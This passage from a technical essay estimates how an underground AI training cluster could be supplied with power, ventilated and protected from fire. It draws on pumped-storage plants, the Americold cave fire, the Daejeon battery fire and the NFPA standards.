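A high-voltage cable is a copper or aluminium core inside thick plastic insulation and a metal sheath. National Grid's *Key milestone as first new Dinorwig electricity cables powered up* describes a new 400 kV circuit to a power station inside a Welsh mountain. The circuit has three cables, each 12.2 km long and made from 14 sections of about 870 m. Their estimated weight is 1,500 tonnes, presumably for all three, which would be about 41 kg per metre of cable. One section could run down a 300 m shaft without a joint, but the cable in the shaft would weigh about 12 tonnes, and crews would have to clamp it to the wall all the way down.

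The alternative is a gas-insulated line, an aluminium tube centred in a wider aluminium pipe. The pipe is about half a metre across and filled with pressurised sulphur hexafluoride, often mixed with nitrogen, which stops current from jumping between the two. The tube contains more metal than a cable core, so it loses less power. One 400 kV line can carry 3,000 A or more, about twice what the largest cluster needs. The lines also contain no plastic that could burn along the tunnel. Several hydropower stations use them in vertical shafts.

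Gas-insulated lines are made of rigid pipes that crews have to weld or bolt together underground in very clean conditions. The insulating gas, sulphur hexafluoride, is much heavier than air, so a leak can collect in low passages and suffocate people. It is also an extremely strong greenhouse gas. Cable is probably better for a long tunnel with bends, and a gas-insulated line for a tall shaft that has to carry the whole supply.

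Direct current is a third option, mainly for a site far from the grid or across water, and the submarine cables that Teague and colleagues cite use it. Direct current needs a large converter station at each end, which is hard to justify for the few kilometres between a surface substation and a cavern.

### From the transformer hall to the rack

The 400 kV circuits would end at transformers in or beside the cavern group. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts when current and voltage rise and fall together. Three 340 MVA units would be just enough to carry 1,000 MW, so the operator would want at least four to keep running if one failed. Large transformers usually contain oil that can burn, which is a good reason to give them their own cavern. From the transformers, 33 kV cables would carry about 91 MW to each of the eleven halls. Each hall would draw 1,590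 A, which would require two circuits.

The last stage needs many small units. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a 2026 paper by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, describes this stage in detail for a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Each main switchboard handles about 3 MW, and panels rated at 197.5 kW feed the racks. A 1,000 MW cluster would need about 330 such switchboards, or 30 per cavern. At 415 V, each would take roughly 4,200 A, so the transformer that supplies it has to stand within a few tens of metres, which means this equipment can't move to the surface.

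Every conversion produces heat. With typical losses, the large transformers in the 1,000 MW case would give off about 4 MW and the small ones 10 MW. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery-backed units that bridge a power cut, could add 25 to 40 MW if all the power always passes through their converters. Ardestani and colleagues allow a further 4% for losses in the racks' power supplies. That is about 33 MW here, and it counts as part of the IT load.

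UPS losses add heat to the caverns, so an underground operator has a reason to avoid them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes two alternatives. In one, power normally bypasses the converters, and the UPS takes over within a few milliseconds of a disturbance. In the other, batteries inside the racks supply direct current for tens of seconds. Either should avoid most of the continuous loss, and with it perhaps 20 MW or more of heat.

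### Spare feeds

For a run of several months, an operator would almost certainly want two circuits in separate tunnels or shafts, so that one fire or rockfall couldn't cut both. A second full-size feed isn't strictly necessary, because a training run can resume after a power cut if the operator has saved its state, but a damaged 400 kV cable can take weeks to repair. Sharing the load between two circuits also halves the current in each and the total heat in the cables. National Grid is replacing the Welsh connection with three circuits on new routes, so the old cables can stay in service during the work.

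The spare feed does not have to carry the full load, because the operator can slow the chips. In simulations by Ardestani and colleagues, lowering the power limit on a GB200 from 1,200 to 900 W cut its power by a quarter and its performance by 12%. Meta's control software already lowers the limits automatically when a switchboard gets close to its rating. A site that lost part of its supply could use the same method to keep training at a reduced rate.

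### Dinorwig and Fengning

Pumped-storage power stations are the best precedent for delivering this much power into rock. They pump water to an upper reservoir when electricity is cheap and release it through turbines when electricity is expensive. While pumping, they draw power from the grid much as a cluster would, and their motors are often inside a mountain.

| | Dinorwig, Wales | Fengning, China |
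|---|---|---|
| Reversible pump-turbines | 6 | 12 |
| Generating capacity | 1,728 MW | 3,600 MW |
| Power drawn while pumping | About 1,650 MW | Roughly 3,600 MW |
| Main hall, length × width × height | 180 × 23 × 51 m | 414 × 25 × 54.5 m |
| Grid connection | Three 400 kV cable circuits, once the replacement is complete | Four 500 kV lines |

The Dinorwig figures come mostly from ENGIE's *Dinorwig Power Station*. The station is 750 m inside the mountain, and National Grid's 400 kV substation is also underground there. The switchgear can carry 4,000 A, which at 400 kV is nearly 2,800 MW. A separate hall, 160 m long, 23 m wide and 17 m high, holds six transformers of about 340 MVA each. They have to be close to the motors, because at 18 kV each motor draws almost 9,000 A. Four of those transformers would be enough for the largest cluster, so its transformer cavern could be smaller than Dinorwig's,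 which has operated since 1984.

Fengning is larger still. ESS News' *World’s largest pumped storage power plant fully operational in China* (2025) gives its hall a width of 25 m, the same as the caverns in the eleven-hall layout. The pumping power in the table is approximate, but NS Energy lists the plant's two variable-speed units slightly higher as pumps (345 MVA) than as generators (330 MVA). Fengning's design allows for 8.71 TWh of pumping a year, almost the same as the 8.76 TWh that a cluster drawing a steady 1,000 MW would use.

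These plants, however, pump for only part of the day. At full power, Fengning would take in its annual 8.71 TWh in about 2,400 hours, an average of less than seven hours a day. Dinorwig needs seven hours to refill its upper reservoir. Cables and transformers can cool between pumping periods, but a cluster would load them day and night for months, so its builders would have to choose equipment rated for continuous use.

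The more important limit is heat. Most of the energy that enters a pumping station leaves in the water it lifts. Fengning's design returns 6.61 of the 8.71 TWh, or 76%, after losses in both directions. Pumping alone probably loses about 13%, and much of that warms the water in the pumps and tunnels. The motors and transformers at Dinorwig might release around 30 MW into the halls, while a cluster with the same supply would release 1,650 MW. Pumped storage is therefore very good evidence that the power can be brought underground, but almost no evidence that the heat can be removed. The underground reactors are the better comparison for heat.

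### Why training makes the load swing

A training cluster's power draw often fluctuates, while a pump's is nearly constant. In each training step, all the accelerators calculate, then exchange results and wait for one another, so their power falls at nearly the same moment. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports an 80% drop in an H100's power within milliseconds, and estimates that a job on 50,000 accelerators could fall from 35 MW to 7 MW and back at each step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models a 67 MW swing for 100,000 H100s, and cites measurements in which swings repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds.

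Accelerators typically draw more than 70% of the power in Meta's racks. If 70% of an 833 MW IT load fell by 80% at once, the site's demand would drop by about 470 MW. The real swing should be smaller, because the racks are never perfectly synchronized and good training software overlaps calculation with communication.

Grid records confirm the effect. Cheerla reports that Dominion, a utility in Virginia, examined a year of measurements and found a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Its engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation, nearly 15 times a second for about two hours. A data centre's owner traced this one to the input stage of the UPS units that were meant to protect its computers.

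Generators can't follow such changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, while *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes training loads that change by tens to hundreds of megawatts a second. Some grid operators now set limits. Song and colleagues report that the operator in Alberta allows a load to change by 10 MW a minute and the one in Denmark allows up to 60 MW a minute. The largest cluster would take 100 minutes to reach full power at Alberta's limit and 17 minutes at Denmark's. The American utility Southern Company sets a 10 MW limit on slow oscillations, those that repeat between once every ten seconds and five times a second.

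Trouble can also start on the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load in the eastern United States switched to backup power after a single fault on a 230 kV line, even though the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly. Cheerla found no model of a particular data centre that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance other than those used to fit it. An operator with an unusual supply, such as long cables into a mountain, would therefore have to test the supply after installation rather than rely on a simulation.

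### Smoothing the swings

The cheapest remedy is to fill the dips in power draw with useless work. Meta's software makes each GB200 run dummy calculations while it waits, at up to nearly 800 W. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses on a site-wide cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. The extra power becomes heat, but an underground site would not need larger pipes because its cooling system has to handle the full load anyway. If the software itself crashes, the method fails and the load drops without warning.

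Capacitors and batteries can smooth changes in power draw without relying on the training software. Jensen and colleagues report that the capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks cover about 60 milliseconds. Their own design adds a filter and a battery to each rack and spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more. They tested it on a 10 kW prototype, less than a tenth of the power of a current rack, so its performance at full size is unproven.

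Smoothing routine swings in load takes little energy storage. Suppose the load drops by 470 MW for half of every 22 seconds, the interval between the largest dips in the trace that Jensen and colleagues used. Batteries could hold the grid draw at its average with only about 0.7 MWh of storage, but they would go through nearly 4,000 shallow cycles a day. A sudden stop takes much more storage. To turn a 470 MW drop into a decline of 60 MW a minute, the batteries have to absorb 31 MWh, and to slow the decline to 10 MW a minute, they have to absorb 184 MWh. They also have to be partly empty when the stop occurs.

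The site also needs backup power. Five minutes of storage for the whole site is enough to save the state of the run and shut down in order. That takes 83 MWh at 1,000 MW, 17 MWh at 200 MW and 4 MWh at 50 MW. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that ordinary UPS batteries last only minutes and are unsuited to repeated load smoothing or long outages, which require larger dedicated batteries.

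A standard grid battery in a 20-foot container holds about 5 MWh, so 17 of them could store the 83 MWh. But each delivers only about 2.5 MW, so supplying 1,000 MW would take 400 containers. These would cover about 6,000 square metres, not counting aisles, which is most of one storey of a cavern. Batteries designed to discharge in minutes would take up much less space.

The large batteries could stand on the surface beside the substation, where a fire would not threaten anyone underground. The power swings would still pass through the shaft cables and the cavern transformers, a weakness of site batteries in general that Jensen and colleagues also note. Those parts have to carry the full load anyway, so the swings would wear them more than overload them. The best arrangement is probably small batteries or capacitors at the racks combined with a large battery on the surface.

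### Gas turbines

An operator who can't get a grid connection, or doesn't want one, has to generate the power on site. Gas turbines are the usual choice on the surface, but underground their air has to be brought in from outside. An efficient plant, which uses the hot exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, takes in roughly 1.4 kg of air a second for each megawatt. For 1,000 MW, that is about 1,200 cubic metres a second coming in and 1,450 going out at around 90 °C. Two large road tunnels in each direction could carry this at 10 m/s. The airflow is only about 2% of what air cooling would need. Turbines without the steam stage would send out about 5,000 cubic metres a second at 600 °C, which an operator would not want to route through a long rock tunnel.

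The efficient plant would also burn 1,750 MW of fuel to make 1,000 MW of electricity. Most of the other 750 MW would end up in the steam plant's cooling water, so the site's heat sink would have to absorb over 50% more heat than it would for the computers alone.

Fuel is the larger burden. In the Thai analysis of an underground data centre, HeadTopics reports that supplying 1,200 MW for a year would take 1.44 to 1.57 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG), assuming an efficiency of 55 to 60% and 50 MJ of heat per kilogram. Those assumptions give 1.26 to 1.38 million tonnes, so the published range is about 14% too high or includes a reserve that the article doesn't mention. On the same basis, a 100-day run at 1,000 MW would burn about 300,000 tonnes, or four cargoes of a large LNG ship. A pipeline could deliver the gas continuously.

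The Thai analysis also calculates that supplying 1,200 MW for one day would take 28.8 GWh of stored electricity. That is nearly three quarters of the energy Fengning's upper reservoir can store, and it would fill more than 5,700 battery containers. Diesel is far more compact. About 7,200 cubic metres could produce the same electricity, and the tank could fit in a small cavern, although the engines would again need air and exhaust tunnels.

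A site without a grid connection also has to absorb its own power swings. *The Power Problem Behind AI*, a trade article by Benson and Surbella that recommends battery systems, warns that these swings put mechanical stress on turbines and can trip the relays that protect the site. The warning is consistent with the ramp rates above. Such a site would depend on its batteries every few seconds, as well as in emergencies.

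### Reactors

A nuclear reactor needs no air for combustion and very little fuel, but putting one in a cavern would add a large amount of heat to remove. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a plant that supplies 1,000 MW also releases about 2,000 MW of waste heat. The cluster then turns the 1,000 MW it receives into heat. If both share one river, the flow needed to cool them with a 10 K rise in water temperature is 72 cubic metres a second, compared with 24 for the cluster alone. Just after a shutdown, the reactor would still give off nearly 200 MW of heat, so its cooling has to work even when the computers are off. A reactor on the surface with its own cooling avoids these problems and needs only a cable to the caverns.

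The naval reactors that Scher and Thiergart compare with AI clusters are a better match for a smaller run. Their example of 100,000 H100s would draw nearly 130 MW, since the NVIDIA datasheet they cite lists 10.2 kW for a server with eight. One of the larger naval reactors or several smaller ones could supply that. But most of the steam in a naval plant usually drives the propellers, so a version for a cluster would need much larger generators. At an efficiency of 25 to 33%, it would also add 260 to 390 MW of waste heat to the cluster's 130 MW. Pipes would have to carry all of this heat from the cavern to a river or the coast.

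## Ventilation, humidity and fire

Fadilpasic's main objection to underground data centres was air quality. Even when water pipes carry away most of the heat, air is still needed for people to breathe, to remove radon and fumes, to cool the parts that have no cold plates, and to clear smoke after a fire. Only the cooling needs a large flow, and that air can circulate inside the halls.

| Job, in the 1,000 MW case | Air flow | Where the air comes from |
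|---|---|---|
| Breathing, 1,000 workers at an office rate | 10 m³/s | Outside |
| Breathing, 1,000 workers at the US tunnelling rate | 95 m³/s | Outside |
| Cooling parts without cold plates | 6,900 m³/s | The halls themselves |
| Extracting smoke from a 5 MW fire | 25 m³/s | Outside |
| Extracting smoke from a 20 MW fire | 70 m³/s | Outside |

### Fresh air, fumes and radon

Office designers commonly supply about 10 litres of outside air a second for each person. A person breathes out roughly 5 millilitres of carbon dioxide a second, so this keeps the level about 500 parts per million above that of outdoor air, which is comfortable. A thousand workers would need 10 cubic metres of air a second, which a duct with a cross-section of one square metre can carry at 10 m/s. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires 200 cubic feet a minute per employee during tunnel construction, nearly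 ten times the office rate. At that rate, the air for 1,000 workers would move at only 1.2 m/s through an access tunnel with a cross-section of 80 square metres.

Vehicles can need more air than people do. Mines often supply about 0.06 cubic metres of air a second for each kilowatt of diesel engine power, so one 300 kW lorry at full power would need 18 cubic metres a second, almost twice what the whole workforce would need at the office rate. Electric tractors produce no exhaust, but they bring lithium batteries underground. Leaked refrigerants and the insulating gas from high-voltage lines can collect in low places, so the site needs gas detectors and extraction near the floor.

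Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and groundwater and causes lung cancer. It harms staff, not computers. In steady conditions its concentration in the air is

concentration = radon entering per second / (fresh air flow + λ × volume)

Here λ is the fraction of radon that decays each second, about 2.1 millionths. Each of the eleven halls in the 1,000 MW layout has about 28,000 square metres of rock surface and 150,000 cubic metres of space. If ordinary rock gives off 0.01 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of radon per square metre each second, the halls' 10 cubic metres a second of fresh air for breathing would hold the concentration at about 230 becquerels per cubic metre. This is just under 300, the European Union's reference level for workplaces. A uranium-rich granite might release ten times as much radon, which would raise the concentration to about 2,300, and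 the breathing supply would then be far too small to control it.

Radon levels at one site can vary greatly with the season. In their 2003 description of the Super-Kamiokande neutrino detector, Hyper-Kamiokande's predecessor in the same Japanese mining district, the physicists reported 2,000 to 3,000 becquerels per cubic metre in the mine air in the warm months and 100 to 300 in the cold ones. Natural draughts bring in fresh air in winter but draw air from deep in the mine in summer. The team piped in outside air and sealed the rock above the detector with a plastic coating, and a data centre could do the same.

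### The heat that liquid leaves behind

If liquid cooling left 15% of the heat uncaptured, slightly more than Lenovo's and HPE's figures imply, an 833 MW IT load would release 125 MW into the air of the halls. The 200 MW case would release 25 MW and the 50 MW case about 6 MW.

None of this air has to leave the cavern. Fans blow it through coils, which are finned pipes with cool water inside, and it returns to the racks at its original temperature. Removing 125 MW takes 6,900 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 K, or about 1.1 per rack. The coil can sit in the rack's rear door, and 20 kW is an ordinary load for a coil there. The whole site needs 3 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10 K. If each pass through the coils lowers the air pressure by 250 Pa, the fans would use about 3 MW.

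Warm coolant is an advantage only for the heat that the liquid picks up at the chip. Cold plates can work with water at 45 °C, but water that warm can't cool air to 25 °C. The coils that cool the air need water at perhaps 15 to 20 °C. A cold river or the sea can provide that for most of the year, but a site that depends on dry coolers would need chillers to cool the air in warm weather. At a typical efficiency, removing 125 MW with chillers would take about 25 MW of electricity.

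The newest racks should greatly reduce the heat that ventilation has to remove. If liquid takes all the heat inside them, as NVIDIA advertises, only the heat that escapes through warm cabinets and pipes would reach the air, probably a few megawatts across 6,300 racks. But NVIDIA's claim covers only the compute racks. By Epoch's ratio, storage, ordinary servers and network equipment account for about 100 MW of an 833 MW IT load, and much of it still relies on air cooling. Losses in the electrical rooms could add up to 50 MW. An underground operator would have good reason to buy liquid-cooled switches and storage as well.

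The coils also have to be reliable. A hall's share of the 125 MW is about 11 MW. If the fans stopped while the computers kept running, that heat would warm 150,000 cubic metres of air by nearly 4 K a minute.

### Condensation and corrosion

Air at 25 °C and 50% relative humidity has a dew point of about 14 °C, so water condenses when the air touches a colder surface. Much of the bare rock at shallow depths in temperate countries is colder than that. At the Gran Sasso physics laboratory, inside an Italian mountain, the rock is at about 7 °C and the natural humidity is close to 100%.

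ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the limits that most server makers follow. The 2021 edition of its thermal guidelines recommends air between 18 and 27 °C with a dew point between −9 and 15 °C. Relative humidity may reach 70% if the air is clean and 50% if it is corrosive. Air counts as clean if metal strips left in the hall for a month build up less than 300 ångströms (30 nanometres) of corrosion on copper and less than 200 on silver.

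Air at 25 °C and 50% relative humidity meets ASHRAE's limits, but its moisture may still condense on the walls. Drying the air to 34% lowers its dew point to about 8 °C, which makes condensation less likely and is still well within ASHRAE's range.

Warming the rock also reduces condensation. A dry granite wall that starts at 8 °C in a hall at 25 °C would pass 14 °C in about seven hours, and after 100 days its surface would be within 2 K of the air. Rock 300 m down may already be above 14 °C. An operator could avoid most condensation on bare walls by heating the halls with dry air before installing the racks. Cold spots would remain where groundwater flows, in the intake tunnels, and on the cooling pipes. A pipe full of river water at 7 °C stays cold as long as the cluster runs, so it needs insulation with an airtight skin.

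Liquid water is a bigger burden than vapour. Builders reduce leaks by grouting (injecting cement into the joints around the cavern), but a well-grouted hall might still take in 10 litres a minute per 100 m of length. The eleven halls together would take in 5.5 litres a second. Pumping that water up 300 m would take about 16 kW before losses. If it evaporated into the halls instead, the dehumidifiers would have to remove more than 13 MW of heat to condense it.

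The usual defence is to catch the water before the air can reach it. Drainage mats against the rock lead it to gutters and a sump, and a waterproof membrane covers the mats. An inner ceiling can stop remaining drips from falling on the racks. A lined wall stays cold longer than a bare one because less heat reaches it, so the lining also needs a vapour barrier on its warm side. Covered drains also reduce radon. Water entering at 5.5 litres a second with 500 becquerels per litre, which isn't unusual in granite, could bring in almost as much radon as the rock surfaces do.

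Fresh air also brings in moisture in summer. At a flow of 10 cubic metres a second, dehumidifiers have to remove about 8 tonnes of water a day to bring outside air at 30 °C and 60% humidity to a dew point of 10 °C. They chill the air to condense the water, then warm it again. The condensation releases only about a quarter of a megawatt of heat, or just over 2 MW at the tunnelling airflow rate.

The risk of corrosion depends on the rock and the site's past use. Sulphide ores and some groundwater release sulphur gases that attack silver and copper, and salt dust draws moisture out of the air onto circuit boards. Limestone is fairly harmless. Metal test strips would be a cheap way to check for corrosive air in a reused mine before the racks arrive.

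### Two months of fire under Kansas City

Fire is where an underground site differs most from a surface one. The best-documented example began on 28 December 1991 in a limestone cave of about 100 acres (40 hectares) that Americold used as a food warehouse in Kansas City, Kansas. *Salvaged Food* (1995), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says the fire started among cleaning compounds, pesticides, paper goods and cooking oil. It reached nearly 2,000 °F (about 1,090 °C) and burned for about two months despite continuous firefighting. The Seattle Times' *Tainted Food Used After Fire* (1993), which draws on a Kansas City Star investigation, gives four months of flaring and smouldering. The longer figure may include hot spots after the main fire.

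The fire stayed in one section of the cave, but smoke spread throughout it. Investigators found toluene, benzene and phenol in the air and on surfaces. State officials embargoed all 245 million pounds of food in the cave, and more than 143 million pounds (65,000 tonnes) went to landfill.

In *Butler Mfg. Co., Inc. v. Americold Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 1994), a tenant and the owner disagreed about how long the smoke and the embargo had made the space unusable. The owner said the leased area needed only minor sweeping and cleaning once the tenant removed its goods, while the tenant said it remained useless until the lease expired, 13 months after the fire. The judge accepted that the space had been unusable for a time but could not determine for how long.

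A fire would probably do more harm to computers than to a bare warehouse floor. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, Peacock, Cleary and colleagues examined how smoke damages electrical equipment through soot deposits and corrosion. Smoke from a fire in one hall could contaminate accelerators throughout an undivided site. Glass (1994), in *An Economic Analysis of the Fire at Americold*, writes that underground facilities are enormous and cheap to use, but that their size lets a disaster do extensive damage.

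The fire's duration is less relevant to a data centre, because a hall of racks contains far less fuel than a food warehouse. National Archives' *special challenges*, on high-density record storage, estimates an hour of fire at 2,000 °F for every 10 pounds of fuel per square foot (49 kg per square metre). A hall with 25 kg of cable and plastic per square metre would burn for perhaps half an hour to an hour in any one place, since plastic holds about twice as much energy as paper. According to the same text, firefighters facing an uncontrolled fire need massive venting, such as a collapsed roof or a missing outer wall, to release the heat. A cavern can't be vented in either way, so its builders have to provide smoke outlets in advance.

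### Smoke, escape and access

Hot smoke collects under the ceiling, and extraction fans have to remove it as fast as the fire adds to it so that the air near the floor stays clear. To keep the smoke at least 4 m above the floor, the standard formula for smoke plumes gives an extraction rate of about 25 cubic metres a second for a 5 MW fire and about 70 for a 20 MW fire. The same mass of fresh air has to enter low down. Either flow fits in a shaft of 10 square metres, but this shaft must be separate from the fresh-air shaft, and the extraction fans have to survive smoke at several hundred degrees.

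The cooling fans in each hall circulate about 630 cubic metres of air a second, equal to the hall's whole volume every four minutes. If that air mixes freely along the hall, the fans would spread smoke from one burning rack through the cavern before most people had reached an exit. The fans therefore have to stop as soon as detectors confirm a fire. The air then heats up within minutes, so the operator also has to cut power to the air-cooled equipment.

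In a 300 m hall with exits only at its ends, someone in the middle has to walk 150 m to get out. That takes about two minutes in clear air but more than eight at 0.3 m/s, the speed to which dense smoke can slow people. American building rules usually allow about 90 m of travel to an exit in an office with sprinklers. Adding an exit halfway along cuts the longest walk to 75 m but requires another junction in the rock. The exit can lead through the 30 m pillar into the next hall, which serves as a refuge if it has its own air supply and two sets of fire doors.

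Smoke can trap people even over short distances. In 2018 a fire broke out in the Interstate Underground Warehouse, a 236-acre former limestone mine in Missouri. Firehouse's *MO Firefighters Rescue Group Trapped by Cave Fire* (2018) reports that a group of workers had driven about an eighth of a mile (200 m) when they crashed and couldn't find their way out through the smoke. Firefighters with breathing apparatus rescued them and worked in rotation, while large fans helped clear the air.

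Breathing apparatus typically gives a firefighter around half an hour of work, which is less time than it would take to walk down the 3 km ramp to a cavern 300 m deep. Crews therefore need a vehicle route that stays free of smoke and a place next to the burning hall to put on their equipment. They also need hydrants, and radio cables along the tunnels, because ordinary radio signals barely pass through rock. A cavern in a hillside with two short, level entrances would be much easier to defend against fire.

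### The battery fire in Daejeon

The closest example of what lithium batteries can do beside working computers is the fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon on 26 and 27 September 2025, although it took place in a surface building. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the official account by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), reports that workers in a fifth-floor computer room were moving lithium-ion batteries to a basement battery room to keep them away from the computers. One battery sparked, and the computer room burned out.

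All 709 government systems in the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. Staff restored 693 systems on site by mid-November and completed the recovery on 30 December by moving others to a second centre in Daegu.

Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) says instead that the failed battery was already in the basement. The official account is more likely, because the room that burned was on the fifth floor.

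A lithium-ion cell that overheats can enter thermal runaway, in which its chemical reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape. This heat then sets off neighbouring cells. According to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*, the centre's gas suppression system activated but was ineffective because such batteries produce their own oxygen. Firefighters also limited their use of water for fear of ruining the computers, which delayed them.

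Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that crews needed nearly ten hours to control the main blaze, which then partly reignited. Nearly 400 battery packs burned. The fire also knocked out the equipment that controlled temperature and humidity, so the government shut systems down to protect them from overheating, including many that were nowhere near the flames. Servers in a cavern would depend even more on this equipment, because opening doors and windows would not cool them.

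Human failings contributed a good deal to the Daejeon fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that South Korea's audit board found that unlicensed subcontractors did the work without safety measures, and that the centre had refused a fire safety inspection. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) adds that the centre had already recognised the risk of lithium batteries in computer rooms. The fire is therefore poor evidence of how often well-run battery rooms catch fire, though it is more useful for understanding how such a fire behaves once it has started.

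A lithium battery's charge affects its fire risk. After a warehouse fire in July 2026, Seoul's fire service crushed two types of small lithium cell in a press. The Korea Times' *Battery tests in Seoul reveal heightened fire risks at full charge* (2026) reports that four out of five cells of each type ignited at full charge and none at 50% or 30%. There were only five tests at each level, and backup batteries don't usually fail by being crushed. Still, the result suggests that keeping batteries partly charged might reduce the risk. Batteries that smooth the cluster's power swings have to be partly empty anyway, so they could run at about half charge. Backup batteries held at 50% would need twice the capacity to supply power for the same five minutes.

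### The rules for caverns and batteries

The main American rules for underground spaces are in the National Fire Protection Association's *Standard on Subterranean Spaces* (NFPA 520, 2025). The standard is binding only where a government or a contract adopts it. NFPA says it addresses difficulty with orientation, excessive travel distances, poor ventilation, communication problems and unusual fire behavior. The standards.ie contents list for the 2021 edition includes noncombustible construction, division into compartments, control of smoke spread, and refuge areas or chambers.

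Whether NFPA's *Standard on Subterranean Spaces* (2021) applies depends on the kind of underground space. It excludes working mines, the basements of surface buildings, and structures built in an open pit and then covered, where the building code already deals with them. It would cover a mined cavern or a converted section of an old mine, but probably not the buried building that The Renaissance System appears to propose.

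The corresponding American standard for stationary batteries is NFPA 855. Its 2023 edition generally limits lithium-ion batteries in a building with other uses to 600 kWh per fire area, a space enclosed by fire-resistant walls. The batteries must be in groups of up to 50 kWh, spaced about 0.9 m apart. An operator can exceed these limits if fire tests and a hazard analysis satisfy the local authority. Within the limits, a 1,000 MW site would need almost 140 fire areas to hold the 83 MWh of batteries that would carry it through a five-minute shutdown. A 50 MW site would need seven fire areas for 4 MWh.

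The 2023 edition also generally prohibits batteries in rooms more than 30 feet (9 m) below the level where people leave the building. A hall 300 m down a ramp would far exceed that limit, but one reached by a level tunnel into a hillside might comply. Switching to supercapacitors would not necessarily avoid the limits. In a first revision of the 2023 text, the NFPA committee gave hybrid supercapacitors, which are part battery, capacity limits similar to those for lithium-ion batteries.

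South Korea responded to the Daejeon fire by checking how public and private data centres separate their battery and server rooms, Asia Business Daily reports. A member of parliament also pointed out that reports meant to show firefighters the location of hazardous materials omit lithium batteries. This would be especially dangerous underground, where crews can't inspect the building from outside before entering.

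### Sprinklers, mist, gas and reduced oxygen

| Method | How it works | What it needs in a cavern | Effect on burning lithium batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | Water cools and wets whatever is burning | Drains and a large sump | Cools neighbouring batteries but may not reach the burning cells |
| Water mist | Fine droplets evaporate, absorb heat and displace some air | High-pressure pumps, preferably small rooms | Cools the room, but less water reaches the cells |
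| Inert gas | Lowers oxygen to about 12.5% for several minutes | Airtight rooms, cylinders and pressure vents | Puts out flames, but the cells can keep heating |
| Reduced oxygen | Keeps oxygen near 15% permanently | Airtight halls and a nitrogen plant | Makes other materials harder to ignite, but doesn't stop thermal runaway |

Sprinklers are probably the best general choice. Each head opens only when it gets hot, so a small fire wets a few racks rather than the whole hall. In a pre-action system, the pipes stay empty until a detector also confirms the fire, which makes accidental leaks unlikely. A common design for electrical and light industrial space supplies about 1.1 cubic metres of water a minute. NFPA 855 specifies roughly 2.8 cubic metres a minute around batteries, or 340 cubic metres over two hours.

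Fighting a lithium battery fire can take a great deal of water. Crews in California sprayed 50,000 gallons (190 cubic metres) on a single burning electric lorry, according to NFPA Journal (2024), enough to cover the floor of a 25 by 300 m hall to a depth of 2.5 cm. The journal notes that fire services still disagree on whether to extinguish such fires or let them burn. An underground operator could hardly let one burn unless the battery room had its own smoke shaft. Lee Duck-hwan, a chemistry professor quoted in The Korea Times' *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges* (2026), says the only way to stop a burning battery is to put it in a container of water. That could work for a module that two people can carry, but not for a 5 MWh battery container.

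Gas is attractive for electronics because it leaves nothing to clean up, but the volume becomes absurd in a large hall. Some of the gas escapes with the air it pushes out, so the amount needed is

gas volume = room volume × ln(1 / (1 − concentration))

Filling an undivided cavern of 150,000 cubic metres to a 40% concentration of extinguishing gas takes about 76,600 cubic metres of gas. An 80-litre cylinder at 300 bar holds around 24 cubic metres, so the cavern would need about 3,200 cylinders. If released over two minutes, the gas would enter at 640 cubic metres a second, and the same volume would have to leave through vents. If the vents stayed shut, the pressure would rise by about half an atmosphere, or 5 tonnes on every square metre of door.

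Liquid nitrogen would take up much less space, about 110 cubic metres in a tank. But boiling it and warming it to room temperature within two minutes would take more than 300 MW of heat. Evacuation would also be difficult, because designers usually allow no more than five minutes for everyone to get out at 12.5% oxygen, and a hall this long leaves little margin.

By contrast, a sealed electrical room of 500 cubic metres needs 11 cylinders. Walls every 20 m would divide each hall into 30 compartments of about 5,000 cubic metres, 15 on each storey. Each compartment would need 106 cylinders, but valves could let one set serve them all if only one burned at a time. Fibres and pipes would pass through the walls in fire-resistant seals. If each compartment had its own cooling coils and fans, the walls would also keep smoke from one fault out of the rest of the hall, so compartments are worthwhile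 even if the operator chooses sprinklers.

Reduced oxygen suits places where few people work. *Fighting Fire* (2024), from the refrigerated-storage trade association GCCA, lists it with sprinklers and heat detectors as an option for automated warehouses. Breathing air with 15% oxygen is comparable to being at an altitude of about 2,700 m, which most healthy people tolerate. But technicians will be repairing a large cluster around the clock, and their fresh air supply would have to be 28% added nitrogen. For 1,000 workers that is about 2.8 cubic metres of nitrogen a second, which might take 2 to 3 MW to produce. That load is manageable, but lowering the oxygen for the whole workforce is harder to justify because it gives no protection against thermal runaway.

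### Leaving the fuel outside

An operator can keep the worst fires out of the caverns by putting large batteries, diesel tanks and generators, and large transformers on the surface. Without large batteries, a fire underground is much less likely to reignite, and the gas suppression that failed in Daejeon has a good chance of working. Moving the diesel tanks and generators removes the largest store of fuel and most of the exhaust fumes from the caverns. A transformer of several hundred megavolt-amperes can hold around 80 tonnes of oil, enough for a fire far larger than the 20 MW case above.

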